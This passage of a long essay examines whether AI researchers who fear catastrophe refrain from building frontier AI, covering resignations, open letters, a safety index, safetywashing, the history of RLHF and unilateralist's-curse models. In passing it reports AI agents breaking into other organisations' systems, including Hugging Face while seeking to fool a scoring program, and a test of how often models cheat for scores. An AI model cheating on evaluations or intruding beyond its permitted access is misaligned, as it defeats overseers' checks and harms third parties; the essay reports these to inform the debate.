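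Even Coxon doesn't think the danger is unavoidable. He is optimistic about agreements between American companies and thinks a temporary ban on improving models may be necessary. He objects to gambling on a rushed attempt at alignment while better options remain. He evidently doesn't accept that development is inevitable, since he asked researchers who tell themselves "it's happening anyway" to call for different conditions instead.

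### The people who warned and stayed

Hubinger replied to Coxon's post, "Jacob is correct here", and kept his job at Anthropic. He added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he considers the risk from present models low. Marks also endorsed the warning. He said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

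A person's estimate of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to predict what they will do. Coxon and Hubinger both worked at Anthropic, saw much of the same evidence and agree that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Their jobs explain part of the difference, since Coxon was making models more capable while Hubinger was trying to make them safe. The rest seems to come from a disagreement about whether Anthropic's presence in the race helps. Kokotajlo and Williams have both put the chance of disaster at 70%, though Kokotajlo's figure also covered catastrophes short of extinction. Of the two, only Kokotajlo had left OpenAI.

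Anthropic isn't the only AI company with worried staff. Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that at the current "frankly terrifying pace" humanity will be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. He thinks no single company or country can solve the problem. Christiano, who has left OpenAI, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

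In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter warns that the world lacks the technical and political tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asks the US government to help create them. One signatory, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, said that AI is progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for", according to Information Age's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

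The signatories asked for the ability to slow everyone down later. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or promise to stop work. That makes sense for people who think one company's restraint would achieve little, but it requires almost no sacrifice from them. The letter is good evidence that many builders are worried, but we can't infer much from it about what they would give up.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own but did not promise to slow down alone. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei, NDTV reported, while Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying the United States would lose to China. By then, according to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model it described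 as significantly more powerful than Astra.

Turner told NDTV that OpenAI and Anthropic should both slow down on their own. He also asked how soon a company that saw no need to slow down would take their place if they stopped altogether. Amodei could use the same question to defend himself. Unlike Amodei, Turner thinks the companies should do more alone even though it won't be enough.

All these calls for a slowdown amount to a promise to hold back if others do. Companies give up little by making this promise while nobody expects the others to agree, but they would have to give up a lot to keep it if the others did. Until that happens, it is hard to tell whether a chief executive would welcome a slowdown or only wants to be seen asking for one.

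### The people nobody counts

Resignations and open letters reveal only a small and unusual part of the group who saw the danger and could have built advanced AI. Newspapers around the world report it when a researcher at Anthropic resigns with a warning, but nobody reports a student's decision not to apply there. To find out how often people who see the danger refrain, one would need to count the whole group, including those who never joined, those who left quietly and those who stayed and kept their fears to themselves.

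The number of public resignations doesn't show what share of people who see the danger refrain from building, because it leaves out those who never apply. Suppose that 2,000 people could work for a frontier developer and believe that its work could be catastrophic. If they all join and ten later resign in public, 0.5% have refrained. If 1,000 never apply, the other 1,000 join, and ten of those resign in public, about half have refrained.

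Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left Google DeepMind after seven years, has said that he turned down offers from other AI companies. Such refusals rarely become public, and few people would have heard of his without the publicity around Coxon's resignation. Rotblat is well known for leaving the atomic bomb project, but nobody kept a proper count of the physicists who avoided working on it.

The silence of those who stay is just as hard to interpret. The frontier companies employ many thousands of people, so most didn't sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Some presumably aren't worried, while others may be worried but dislike the letter's proposals or fear for their careers.

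Departures are also hard to interpret because people often leave technology companies for better pay, new projects or a different city. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's staff stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes best, this is the opposite of what we would expect from the loose form of the restraint claim. It fits better with the idea that people who fear AI will work for a developer they believe is careful. But the figures cover all kinds of employees, don't measure what each one believed, and predate the break-ins of 2026.

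Money also affects when people leave. Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to sell shares to the public as early as mid-October 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Staff who own shares have a strong reason to stay until they can sell them. If many people leave after the sale, they might be acting on fears they had held for years, or leaving for reasons unrelated to the danger.

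### How to measure restraint

A proper study would start before people choose their jobs, because someone who has accepted a well-paid job at a frontier developer has a reason to start believing that the work is safe. Researchers could recruit, say, 2,000 doctoral students in machine learning and ask them in confidence each year how likely a catastrophe is if someone builds superintelligence, how far a careful developer could lower that chance, and whether someone else will build it anyway. The answers would separate people who think the danger is large from those who think it is unavoidable, which the AI Impacts question doesn't do.

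The researchers would then follow the students for about ten years, recording which jobs they applied for, which offers they turned down and when they left each job. They would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, although many projects involve both. They would also need to compare people with similar offers, since someone no frontier developer wants to hire can't show restraint by staying away.

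If the strict form of the restraint claim is true, almost none of the students who think the danger is unavoidable should take a job making frontier models more capable. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 think so, and that 15% of the others take such jobs. At the same rate, about 15 of the 100 would take them, so chance would be an unlikely explanation if only two or three did. Even then, those students might have stayed away for other reasons, such as disliking large companies. The evidence that seeing the danger led to restraint would be much stronger if students who changed their minds about the danger also changed their career plans soon afterwards.

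A cheaper experiment could offer people hypothetical jobs that differ at random in pay, in the kind of work and in whether a rival would build the same system anyway. It would show whether believing that others will build makes people less likely to refrain, as Grace expects. But people lose no income by turning down a hypothetical job, so their answers may overstate how often they would refuse a real one.

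Frontier developers could provide better evidence without a survey, because they know how many people turned down their job offers before and after the Hugging Face break-in became public. If refusals rose at these developers but not at other technology companies, that would suggest that some people saw the danger and stayed out. Pay records would help show how much money they gave up.

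## Are the cautious developers also the capable ones?

The reassuring conclusion is that nobody will build a dangerous superintelligence, because competent developers will decline to and reckless ones will fail. This holds only if the competent developers are also the cautious ones. If a reckless company is just as capable as a cautious one, it can build the system even if the cautious company declines to.

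### Three kinds of competence

Building capable AI systems, judging how dangerous they are, and making them safe are different skills, and a developer can have one without the others.

Thomas Midgley, an American chemist, was a superb inventor. In 1921 he found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and in 1928 he helped create the first CFC for use in refrigerators. He judged the danger of lead badly. In 1924, after workers making the additive had died, he breathed its vapour for a minute in front of reporters to show that it was harmless, although he had already had lead poisoning. He worked on CFCs to make refrigerators safer, because the gases they replaced were poisonous or flammable. Chemists did not work out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, thirty years after his death.

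Someone can also judge a danger well and still have no remedy for it. Hubinger, for example, fears extinction but says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

The reassuring conclusion depends on skilled AI developers also having good judgement. Even if skill and judgement were strongly linked, that might not be enough, because every team able to build a superintelligence would have to stop.

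### Whether cutting corners holds a company back

In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies often compete by cutting corners, and they give two examples from other industries.

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars detected when a test was under way and reduced emissions. On the road, the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal American limit of nitrogen oxides. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a flight control system had pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Yudkowsky and Soares say managers knew about flaws in the system and played them down. They think both companies were under pressure to get high-performance products to market sooner and more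 cheaply than their rivals, and point out that both are still very large companies.

Volkswagen fits their argument well. The scandal cost it more than €30 billion, but in 2016, the year after it broke, Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. Boeing fits it less well, because American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months and Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025.

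Two firms are enough to refute the claim that reckless companies always fall behind, but not to estimate how often such companies succeed, because Yudkowsky and Soares picked firms that had survived. Takata, a Japanese company whose airbags could explode and spray metal at drivers, went bankrupt in 2017. OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible that no independent body had certified. It stopped operating in 2023, after the vessel imploded and killed five people, including the company's chief executive. To make a fair estimate, someone would need to list corner-cutting firms before knowing how they fared.

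Volkswagen and Boeing had also built up decades of engineering skill before they cut these corners, which shows that competent companies can become reckless. For AI, this may be more worrying than a reckless beginner becoming competent, since the leading developers are already very good at building. None of the four firms faced much of a penalty until the harm was done or somebody exposed the cheating, which took seven years in Volkswagen's case. Penalties that come only after the harm can't deter developers from building a superintelligence that kills everyone.

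Yudkowsky and Soares also point to xAI, which won a US Defense Department contract in July 2025 while, according to a headline they reproduce, a version of its chatbot Grok was still identifying as Adolf Hitler. The contract shows that Grok's behavior didn't deter one large customer, but it is weak evidence about whether xAI could build AI as well as its more careful rivals.

### Safety grades beside capability

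The best direct comparison of AI developers comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, campaigns for limits on superintelligence. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. These include how companies test for dangerous abilities, protect whistleblowers and plan for systems that match or exceed human abilities, an area the index calls existential safety. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

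| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

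The two companies with the best grades also had the most capable models in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Astra was three points behind on a similar index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

The order further down is less clear. The institute chose its companies in April 2026, partly from their rankings on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between answers from two unnamed models. DeepSeek then had no model in the top ten for capability. The institute also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia, which may be why it included Mistral. So at least one of the three companies with an F, and perhaps two, had fallen behind the leaders, as the reassuring conclusion predicts.

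xAI is harder to fit in. The institute chose companies mainly for having built some of the most capable models, and it found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. It also found no procedure linking xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model. xAI had ranked fourth in the previous edition and fell to seventh.

Nine companies is a small sample, but it still provides some evidence. If safety grades were unrelated to capability, the two most capable companies would get the top two grades by chance about once in 36 times, because there are 36 ways to pick two companies out of nine.

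But the same arithmetic gives a reason to distrust the result. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, which would happen by chance only once in 126 times, although Z.ai beat Alibaba by just a hundredth of a point. Answering the survey counts as one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. xAI fell in the first edition for which it sent no answers. The grades may therefore partly measure how willing a company is to talk about safety, or how many staff it can spare to do so. Rich companies can afford both better models and more people to write safety reports.

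The sample also leaves out developers that never reached the frontier. If caution slows a company so much that it never gets there, nobody grades it, and the cautious companies in the sample will look more capable than cautious companies usually are.

A good grade isn't proof of safety either. The institute had to rely mostly on what companies publish, and it couldn't check their claims or judge how well they protect their models from theft. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the public learned in July that agents from the two top-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had broken into other organisations' systems. The reviewers might have given lower grades if they had known. But both companies deserve some credit for publishing the details, and a company with an F might have had similar breaches without looking for them.

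Even the best grades are poor. The reviewers were supposed to use an absolute standard rather than compare companies, and no company did better than a D+ on existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the four highest-ranked companies had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. In a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades, the reviewer Stuart Russell said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Some reviewers were already critics of the industry, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Someone who doubts that such a ban is wise will think the grades too harsh. But the reassuring conclusion requires capable developers to refrain from building advanced AI, and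 the grades show only that some are more careful than Mistral.

### When a safety score measures capability

Four of the index's nine indicators of current harm use benchmarks, standard tests that give each model a score. Some companies may therefore get better safety scores simply because their models are more capable.

Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues studied this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of dozens of language models on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They then calculated a capability score for each model,

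capability = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ,

where each *z* is the model's result on one test and the weights *w* are the ones that best capture the differences between models. Statisticians call this the first principal component. Finally they checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with models' general capabilities. The link was strong for a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for one on everyday moral judgements. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety without having done any safety work, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

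A small change in how a safety test is scored can determine whether its results track capability. Suppose one model gives each of its answers a 50% chance of being right and is right half the time, while another says 90% and is right nine times in ten. Both state their chances accurately. But the Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated chance and the result, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, so the second appears safer only because it gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked capability closely, while a measure that only compares stated chances with success rates hardly did.

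On other tests the more capable models did worse, for example because they knew more about making biological and chemical weapons. The study argues that safety researchers who want to show progress should use tests on which a model can't do better simply by becoming more capable.

The correlated tests still matter, because if capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, whatever the cause. LeCun could take the correlation as good news, since some safety problems may shrink as systems improve. But a high score on such a test is not evidence that the developer was careful.

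More recent results are also mixed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of how leading models behave as agents, which the company Gray Swan began publishing in late 2026. One set of 25 scenarios measures how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Except for Google's, these results roughly match the index. But in tests where attackers hid instructions in material the model had to read, two other Google models resisted best, with Anthropic's close behind.

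Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's smaller, cheaper line of models, so its poor result may reflect a lack of capability, a lack of care or both. The two tests give opposite impressions of how careful Google is, and neither is enough to judge the company. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings, though its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A low rate of cheating on 25 scenarios is limited reassurance about OpenAI, whose earlier agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to fool a scoring program.

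### How safety researchers helped to build the leading models

Richard Ngo (2026) argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers did much of the work that made AI systems more capable over the past decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capability research has "lost most of its meaning". Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism.

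His main example is learning from human feedback, which researchers usually call RLHF. A language model that has only learned from text continues whatever someone types, which isn't the same as answering a question. To train it to be helpful, a company asks people to compare two answers, A and B, to the same question. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

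1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*)).

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 88% when A is two points ahead. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Safety researchers liked this method because people can often recognise good behaviour, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop it, saw it as a step towards supervising systems more capable than people. It also made models far more useful, apparently more so than making them a hundred times larger. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model, trained with human feedback, to those of GPT-3, although the InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and GPT-3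 had 175 billion. Ngo notes that Beth Barnes of METR thinks the result is probably exaggerated, because the raters' own preferences had shaped the training.

OpenAI's safety researchers also helped make models larger. Amodei pushed for larger models, arguing in part that safety research needed them, and led the expansion to GPT-3. In 2020 he and his colleagues published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power. In their formula the error is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is computing power, so ten times as much reduces the error by about 11%. The gain is modest, but companies could now estimate what they would get for their money. Ngo says the paper made many academics take general AI seriously. Ngo first criticised Amodei for refusing to hold it back, then withdrew the criticism after a reader showed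 that OpenAI had kept it private for about six months.

The last step in Ngo's account is WebGPT, a 2021 project to let a language model browse the internet. John Schulman, who led it, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. A commenter from the same part of OpenAI says he told them at the time that this was a poor reason. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited many of WebGPT's methods and much of its code, and a researcher from the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought many billions of dollars into the industry.

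DeepMind's first large language model has a similar history. Geoffrey Irving, who now puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, worked on language models at OpenAI and then persuaded his new colleagues at DeepMind to take them seriously. He started the project in 2020 and later led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic built its own chatbot at about the same time. Ngo thinks OpenAI's team probably justified releasing ChatGPT by saying that someone else would release something similar anyway. But many of the people most likely to do so were other researchers who worried about AI and were making the same argument.

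Google also built a chatbot, LaMDA, which it announced in 2021. It trained LaMDA on web text and conversations, then refined it with examples people had labelled, without this kind of reinforcement learning. Google kept LaMDA from the public, partly for fear that it would say false or offensive things. That caution lasted until a rival released ChatGPT, and Google hurried out LaMDA's successor, Bard, within months. LaMDA suggests that chatbots would have arrived without safety researchers, though perhaps later and in a worse form.

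Christiano makes a similar point in his own defence. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of human feedback. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that good examples would have been much harder to collect. He also thought human feedback gave developers finer control, including over the offensive remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots.

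Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT result, but he seems to have misread it. He says the larger model had been trained on examples, which would make the result a direct test of Christiano's claim. The paper's main comparison was with the original GPT-3, which hadn't had that training. So the result shows that human feedback works very well, but not that training on examples would have worked much worse.

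Christiano also argues that if researchers avoid an easy improvement, people will underestimate AI for longer, and progress will be faster and more sudden once somebody makes it. Ngo objects that safety researchers used this argument to justify speeding up whatever they happened to be working on, always assuming that something else, such as the supply of chips, would slow progress later. A reader replied that the pace of progress matters most once AI is nearly dangerous, because developers and governments will learn most in those months. If chips are still scarce then, reaching that point early could give people more time when they need it. This reply is reasonable in principle, but it requires someone to know years in advance what will limit progress, and researchers who enjoy the work have a strong incentive to make the guess that justifies it.

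Marks, of Anthropic, accepts that he would probably have made the same choices as Christiano. In his reply to Ngo, he says that alignment work is almost bound to make AI more profitable, since many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults. He wants a proper account of the benefits. Current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they usually reason in words that people can read. He attributes both partly to earlier safety work. Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he complains that people who set out to put safety ahead of capability did nearly the reverse and haven't been honest about it. After another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early paper on human feedback, Ngo conceded that the research may have been a reasonable bet at the time.

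### The competent people who held back

*What just happened?* describes how Christiano, Amodei and Irving, who were excellent at building AI, worried about where it would lead and built it anyway. This history is hard to reconcile with the view that competent people see the danger and refrain from building. It is equally hard to reconcile with the alarming conclusion that the people who build AI have failed to see the danger.

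Still, some capable people did hold back. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague on systems made up of many agents, says that in early 2023 he and his colleagues discussed how to make language models much better by giving them space to write out their thoughts and software they could use to act. They didn't publish these ideas because they thought doing so would speed up AI. Ngo says that a researcher known as Janus did much the same with an early version of step-by-step reasoning, more than a year before it became common. Another researcher in the discussion fits the restraint claim almost perfectly. He thinks he could earn ten times his income by working on capabilities, but he turns it down because he doesn't want to die.

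Their restraint seems to have changed little. Other people soon had the same ideas, and step-by-step reasoning is now central to the leading models. Kulveit says his group got almost no credit for what it chose not to do and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026. He thinks the group could have become richer and better known if it had not held back.

When competent people choose not to work in the field, it doesn't necessarily lose the ability to build advanced AI. But it does lose some of the people who would have argued for stopping, and those people give up much of the standing that would have made others listen. Ngo's own history got attention partly because he had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, as Kulveit pointed out.

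## Whose estimate of the danger is distorted by selection?

Selection may make the people who build advanced AI too optimistic about its danger and the critics too pessimistic. When worried researchers stay out of AI development, the people who remain are less worried, on average, than everyone who could have joined. Similarly, few of the people who campaign against superintelligence would have taken up the cause if they had found the arguments weak. Both are selection effects, because people's views of the danger influenced which group they joined.

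### The curse of winning

In 1971 three petroleum engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield offered an explanation for the poor returns on offshore drilling leases won at auction. Suppose an oilfield is worth $10 million, but the bidders' estimates range from $5 million to $20 million. The company with the $20 million estimate bids the most, wins the lease and loses money. The average estimate may be about right, but the winner's is much too high. The more bidders there are, the higher the top estimate is likely to be. Economists call this the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that everyone else in the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner paid.

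*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same reasoning to people who are trying to do good. When any one of several parties can act alone, the party that most overrates the action is the most likely to act, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner called Thomas Austin did so in 1859, believing that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland.

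Joseph Rotblat, who later left the atomic bomb project, is a more complicated case. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other physicists had noticed this too. Once war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this set off the British bomb project, though historians usually give more of the credit to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. Rotblat's silence could have kept the idea secret only if everyone else who had it had also stayed silent.

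### A model of the decision to build

Suppose several developers could build a powerful AI system, and its true value to the world is −1, so nobody should build it. No developer knows this. Each developer's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each developer builds the system if its own estimate is positive.

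A developer therefore builds only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of *n* developers builds is

1 − 0.84ⁿ.

In the model, the chance that a bad project goes ahead is about 50% when four developers can start it, 58% with five and 82% with ten. This happens even though none of the developers is greedy or careless and their estimates are right on average.

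The developers who build have overrated the project by about 1.5 on average, so they think it is worth about +0.5. They don't necessarily underrate the danger, because the value of building also includes the benefits of AI and, for a developer like Anthropic, the good it hopes to do by being more careful than its rivals. Amodei could be right to put the chance of catastrophe as high as 25% and still overrate the project by overrating his own company.

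### When the curse is weaker

The model assumes that developers' errors are independent, which isn't true of real developers. If they all shared the same error, the chance that anyone builds would stay at 16% however many developers there were. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the chance is about 41% with five developers and 54% with ten. Shared errors weaken the curse but make mistakes harder to notice, because developers at different companies who are wrong in the same way will agree with each other.

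Developers can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Experienced bidders offer less than they think an item is worth, because they ask what it would be worth if they won. A developer can similarly ask what it would believe if everyone else able to build the system had decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious developers should be when projects are as likely to be good as bad and the estimates are fairly noisy. With two developers, each should build only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

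This correction works well in the example. If four developers use a threshold of 1, the chance that anyone builds the harmful system falls from 50% to about 9%. If the system is good, with a true value of +1, the chance that someone builds it is still about 94%. But the calculation requires each developer to know how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and the philosophers doubt that people could usually do this calculation.

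A simpler remedy is a vote. If five developers hold one and follow the majority, the chance of building the harmful system falls from 58% to 3%. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought", since a developer can still believe the majority is wrong. The paper notes that it is hard to decide who should vote, because some people can't undertake a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the ability. A vote among frontier developers would leave out researchers who avoided the field because they feared it.

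If building is good, the curse does almost no harm, because with a true value of +1, at least one of five uncorrected developers is virtually certain to build. The problem reverses when any one party can block a project, as with a pause in AI development that fails if a single developer refuses to take part. If a pause is worth +1 and each of five developers judges it with the same random error, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse.

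History may also count against too much deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought progress, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. For AI, a better answer is that most mavericks who were wrong did damage that other people could survive and repair.

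### Whether money explains more

The model leaves out private gain. A company whose models are a few months behind may sell access at a loss while its rivals earn large margins, so its executives have a reason to keep building, whatever they think the technology's value to the world is. Most of them are more like ordinary chief executives, who want profits and market share, than like philosophers whose estimate of that value happened to be wrong.

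Adding a private gain to the model makes the objection more precise. Suppose each developer would gain 1 from building and values this as much as a gain of 1 for the world. It then builds whenever its estimate of the project's value is above −1. Since the true value is −1, each developer has a 50% chance of building. The chance that at least one of five builds rises from 58% to 97%, but the average builder's overestimate falls from 1.5 to 0.8. If the private gain is 2, each developer has an 84% chance of building, and the average overestimate among builders falls to 0.3.

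So the more that money explains a developer's decision to build AI, the less an outsider can conclude from that decision about the developer's judgement of the danger. The company leaders' statements fit this fairly well. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent runs from the median answer in the latest survey of AI researchers to well above it. If the companies had simply been founded by the people least afraid of AI, one would expect a lower estimate.

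Developers' views on a slowdown can also help distinguish the two explanations. Those who build only because their rivals do should welcome a rule that slows everyone, while those who think the current pace is good for the world should oppose it. Amodei and Altman's support for coordination suggests that they build because of competition, though they gave up little by expressing it.

### Why people who know the whole case tend to believe it

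Critics of AI development often complain that sceptics haven't engaged with the arguments. In an essay quoted at length in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), the economist Philip Trammell explains why this complaint can mislead. People who encounter an unusual claim hear a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the round weak leave, while the rest raise their objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. How strong a round seems depends partly on how strong it is and partly on chance.

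Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five rounds, and each round satisfies 80% of the people who hear it while the rest stop listening. About 410 people reach the last round and 328 of them accept it, so 80% of the people who have heard the whole case believe it. If all 1,000 had listened to the end and kept any objection they formed on the way, only 33% would believe it.

The believers would also feel more secure than they should. Each sceptic dropped out over one step in the argument, and most people who heard that step accepted it. So the believers can truthfully say that most informed people agree with them, and that each sceptic's objection fails to persuade most people who know the answer to it. Trammell points out that they could say this whether the claim was true or false.

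The filter makes agreement among the well informed weaker evidence that the fears about AI are right, but it isn't evidence that they are mistaken, because a correct argument with five steps would lose listeners in the same way. People whom safety ideas didn't persuade may also have stopped reading about them, which is another possible explanation for Field's finding that machine learning researchers who knew more about these ideas were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated.

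Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, thinks this gives critics too much credit. He was slow to accept the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. Over about four years he read the replies from sceptics, and he was swayed because many of them didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that bad replies are some evidence for a claim, but thinks the filter limits how much, because the people who could have written the best replies may have left at the first step without writing anything.

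The writer 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 also quotes, adds that a weak or off-putting early step can protect later steps from criticism. Some email fraudsters tell an obviously implausible story so that only gullible people reply. A movement can unintentionally filter its audience in the same way if its leaders are so rude or its opening claims so strange that likely critics stop reading. Its members may then conclude that nobody can answer their deeper arguments.

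In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere observes that selection also affects which arguments people discover and pass on. Someone convinced that AI could kill everyone may spend a career looking for further reasons to think so and teaching them to newcomers, while someone unconvinced has little reason to spend more than an afternoon on a rebuttal. When a newcomer compares the arguments on each side, the difference therefore partly reflects how much time people spent developing them.

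That imbalance was probably larger in 2023 than it is now, because optimists have since gained money and a motive to make their case. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

Trammell's filter can also work inside a frontier company. New staff hear that the danger is real, that someone will build the technology anyway and that their employer will be more careful than others. Those who stop believing one of these claims may resign, as Coxon did. After a few years, most of the people who know the company's reasoning best will accept it, and they may think that outsiders who object haven't understood it.

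### Picking the worst threat from a long list

A related effect, the optimizer's curse, can mislead even someone who has no stake in the answer and considers every argument. Anyone who estimates the size of many things and then picks the largest will probably pick one they have overestimated. Lists of threats to humanity may have this problem, because the threat at the top could be the most dangerous or just the most overestimated.

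A blogger simulated this selection effect in 2026. An imaginary analyst considers 100 threats, each with some true chance of causing extinction. Each chance is at least one in ten million, and for every tenfold increase in danger there are only a tenth as many threats at least that dangerous. The analyst errs in both directions, and about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. In a typical run, the threat with the highest estimate appears to have about a 1% chance of killing everyone, but its true chance is around one in a million. The median overestimate for the top-ranked threat is more than 50,000-fold.

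The size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. With ten threats instead of 100, the median overestimate falls to about 1,000-fold. If the typical error is a factor of ten instead of 100, it falls by roughly a factor of 100. Selection also exaggerates speculative threats, which are hard to estimate, more than familiar ones. When half the threats have the larger typical error and half the smaller, the top speculative threat typically looks 175 times as dangerous as the top familiar one, although the familiar one is actually about four times as dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

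One reply is that most people who give a figure for AI have never ranked 100 threats. The blogger answers that people ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody else once put AI near the top of a list, and later estimates may have repeated the error in that ranking. Another reply is that different groups keep putting AI near the top, which random errors wouldn't cause. The blogger answers that these groups know and influence each other. That may be true, but it means neither agreement nor disagreement between groups would be evidence against the model.

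The assumption about the true chances matters more, and the blogger accepts that the argument is most likely to fail there. The pattern of many small dangers and few large ones comes from comparing events of one kind, such as earthquakes of different sizes, and may not hold across threats as different as nuclear war and AI. With the numbers above, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true risk of 1% or more is only about one in 1,000. The simulation therefore rests on the assumption that large threats almost certainly don't exist. Someone who has specific reasons to think that building a more intelligent species is dangerous won't accept that assumption.

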